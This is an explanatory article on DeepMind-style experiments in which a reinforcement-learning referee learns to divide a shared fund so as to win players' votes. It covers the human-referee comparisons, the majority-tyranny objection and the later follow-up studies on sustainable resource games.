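Collecting human data is slow and expensive. If people quickly learn to maximise their own earnings, simulated players who do the same should be good enough for training a rule. Koster and colleagues tested this in Experiment 3 by training a second rule on such players. After each round, these players adjusted their contributions in whichever direction would have raised their earnings if the others' contributions had stayed the same. They voted by the same formula as the imitation players.

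With unequal endowments, the resulting rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and the poorer players received a large share of a small amount. Of 736 new participants, 57.2 percent preferred the rule trained on imitations of people to this one, and groups also earned more under it. The two rules did about equally well when endowments were equal.

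The simulated players differed from people in two ways that could have hidden the danger. They knew exactly how the referee would respond to a small change in their contribution, while people had to infer it from a few payouts. They also adjusted their contributions in small steps, so a simulated rich player might keep giving even when she would have earned more by switching straight to keeping everything. The experiment does not show which difference mattered.

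*The Good Shepherd* (2022) describes a rule that was trained on simulated learners in a similar four-player game and still performed well when tested with 236 groups of people.

### Could trained people do better?

In Experiment 4, 61 former players took over the referee's job. Koster and colleagues first trained them for up to an hour to divide the fund among simulated players. Each referee then divided it among four new players, who also played under the learned rule. Referees earned £2 for every vote they received. All the groups had endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4.

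Players preferred the learned rule to human referees in 62.4 percent of votes. The referees responded less to what people contributed. They were less willing to give the rich player a low payout, and they rewarded poorer players too little for giving much of what they had. They could take earlier rounds into account, which the learned rule could not, but this did not make them more popular. The researchers delayed the learned rule's decisions to match human speed, so its success was not due to faster play.

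The learned rule beat the average referee, whose training consisted of three simulated games and a later short refresher, but people may still be able to devise an equally popular rule. In the same setting, endowment-relative sharing won 48.2 percent of the votes against the learned rule, so a referee who had applied that formula would probably have come close to a tie.

### Majority approval as a goal

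Koster and colleagues did not want to choose a goal for the group, such as maximum earnings or maximum equality, so they left that judgement to the players by asking them to vote. But a rule that maximises votes can sacrifice a minority whenever the majority gains from it. The researchers acknowledge this danger, which they call the "tyranny of the majority".

They reply first that the minority in their game was the rich player, as in most societies. She also had some protection, because the others needed her coins and she could withhold them. This reply does not cover a poor minority. Suppose three players have 10 coins each, one has 2, and everyone contributes fully. Endowment-relative sharing gives each of the four 12.8. If the referee instead pays the poor player nothing, she will keep her 2 coins, and the other three will divide a fund of 48 and earn 16 each. Three of the four voters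 gain, and the poor player's refusal to contribute hardly hurts them. The experiments included no group of this kind.

The learned rule treats every player's position alike and does not use what individuals did in earlier rounds, so it cannot single out a particular person. But it depends on endowments, and a rule trained the same way for groups with a rich majority could put everyone with a small endowment at a disadvantage.

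Koster and colleagues also suggest adding protections for minorities to the goal that the program maximises, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy. This is feasible, but someone has to decide which protections to add and how much weight to give them, which brings back some of the judgement that voting was meant to replace. Finally, they reply that people should keep control by choosing the rival rules, examining what the program produces and deciding whether to use it. They reject any reading of the study as support for "AI government".

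In their review, Tacchetti and colleagues describe the field as still largely at the proof-of-concept stage and raise further problems. Voting on a finished rule leaves out deliberation, institutions and representatives, which also help to make decisions legitimate. People who know that a program will learn from their behaviour may play or vote strategically to influence the rule. The program also needs good models of how people will behave under its rule, but researchers can only observe that behaviour once the rule exists.

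The votes came from online participants in Britain and the United States who learned the rules by playing. Nobody told them that one referee was a machine. Koster and colleagues accept that some might have preferred a human referee if they had known, and that people might respond differently if someone explained the rule to them.

### Later experiments

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to choose a strong rival in advance. People played two blocks under the same rule and voted for the block they preferred. The first rule divided the fund at random. The blocks differed only because people played differently, but the votes still showed which outcomes they liked. The researchers trained a new rule on these data, tried it on new people and repeated the process until the seventh version brought no further gain.

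This method needed about a quarter as many games and produced a similar rule, which paid almost nothing for low contributions, so the threshold is unlikely to be an accident of the original training procedure. In the final test, the new rule won 54.3 percent of the votes against endowment-relative sharing, just short of conventional statistical significance. Contributions were about the same under both rules.

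Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the idea to other games instead of repeating the original elections. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) models a planner who allocates resources in overlapping local groups. *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which players vote each round on how to divide the fund, and some must pay to vote.

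The closest follow-up with people changed the goal from votes to earnings. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a game in which four players share a pool of up to 200 units. In each round, the referee allocates units from the pool, and each player decides how many to return. Returned units grow by 40 percent. The game ends if the pool is empty.

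Equal allocation usually emptied the pool. Proportional allocation kept it going longer but permanently shut out players once they returned nothing, because they then received nothing to return. None of the 40 games under this rule reached the last round with all four players still active. The learned rule raised total earnings by about 150 percent over proportional allocation and reduced the Gini coefficient from almost 0.4 to just over 0.2. When players returned nothing, it typically excluded them for one to five rounds and then gave them a generous allocation. It also divided the units more equally when the pool was full.

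The researchers then wrote a simple formula that imitates this behaviour. It allocates a share α of the pool in proportion to what players last returned and the rest equally, with

α = 1 − (pool/200)^22

The allocation is 90 percent proportional when the pool holds 180 units, 68 percent at 190 and fully equal at 200. In a second experiment, groups earned about as much under the formula as under the learned rule, and the formula produced less inequality. A retrained version of the learned rule later produced higher earnings than the formula, but again more inequality.

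Players clearly preferred the formula, even to the retrained rule that earned them more in total. They found it fairer and easier to understand. However, the experimenters had explained how the formula worked, whereas they had said only that the learned rule aimed to maximise everyone's earnings. Some of the formula's popularity may therefore have come from the explanation.
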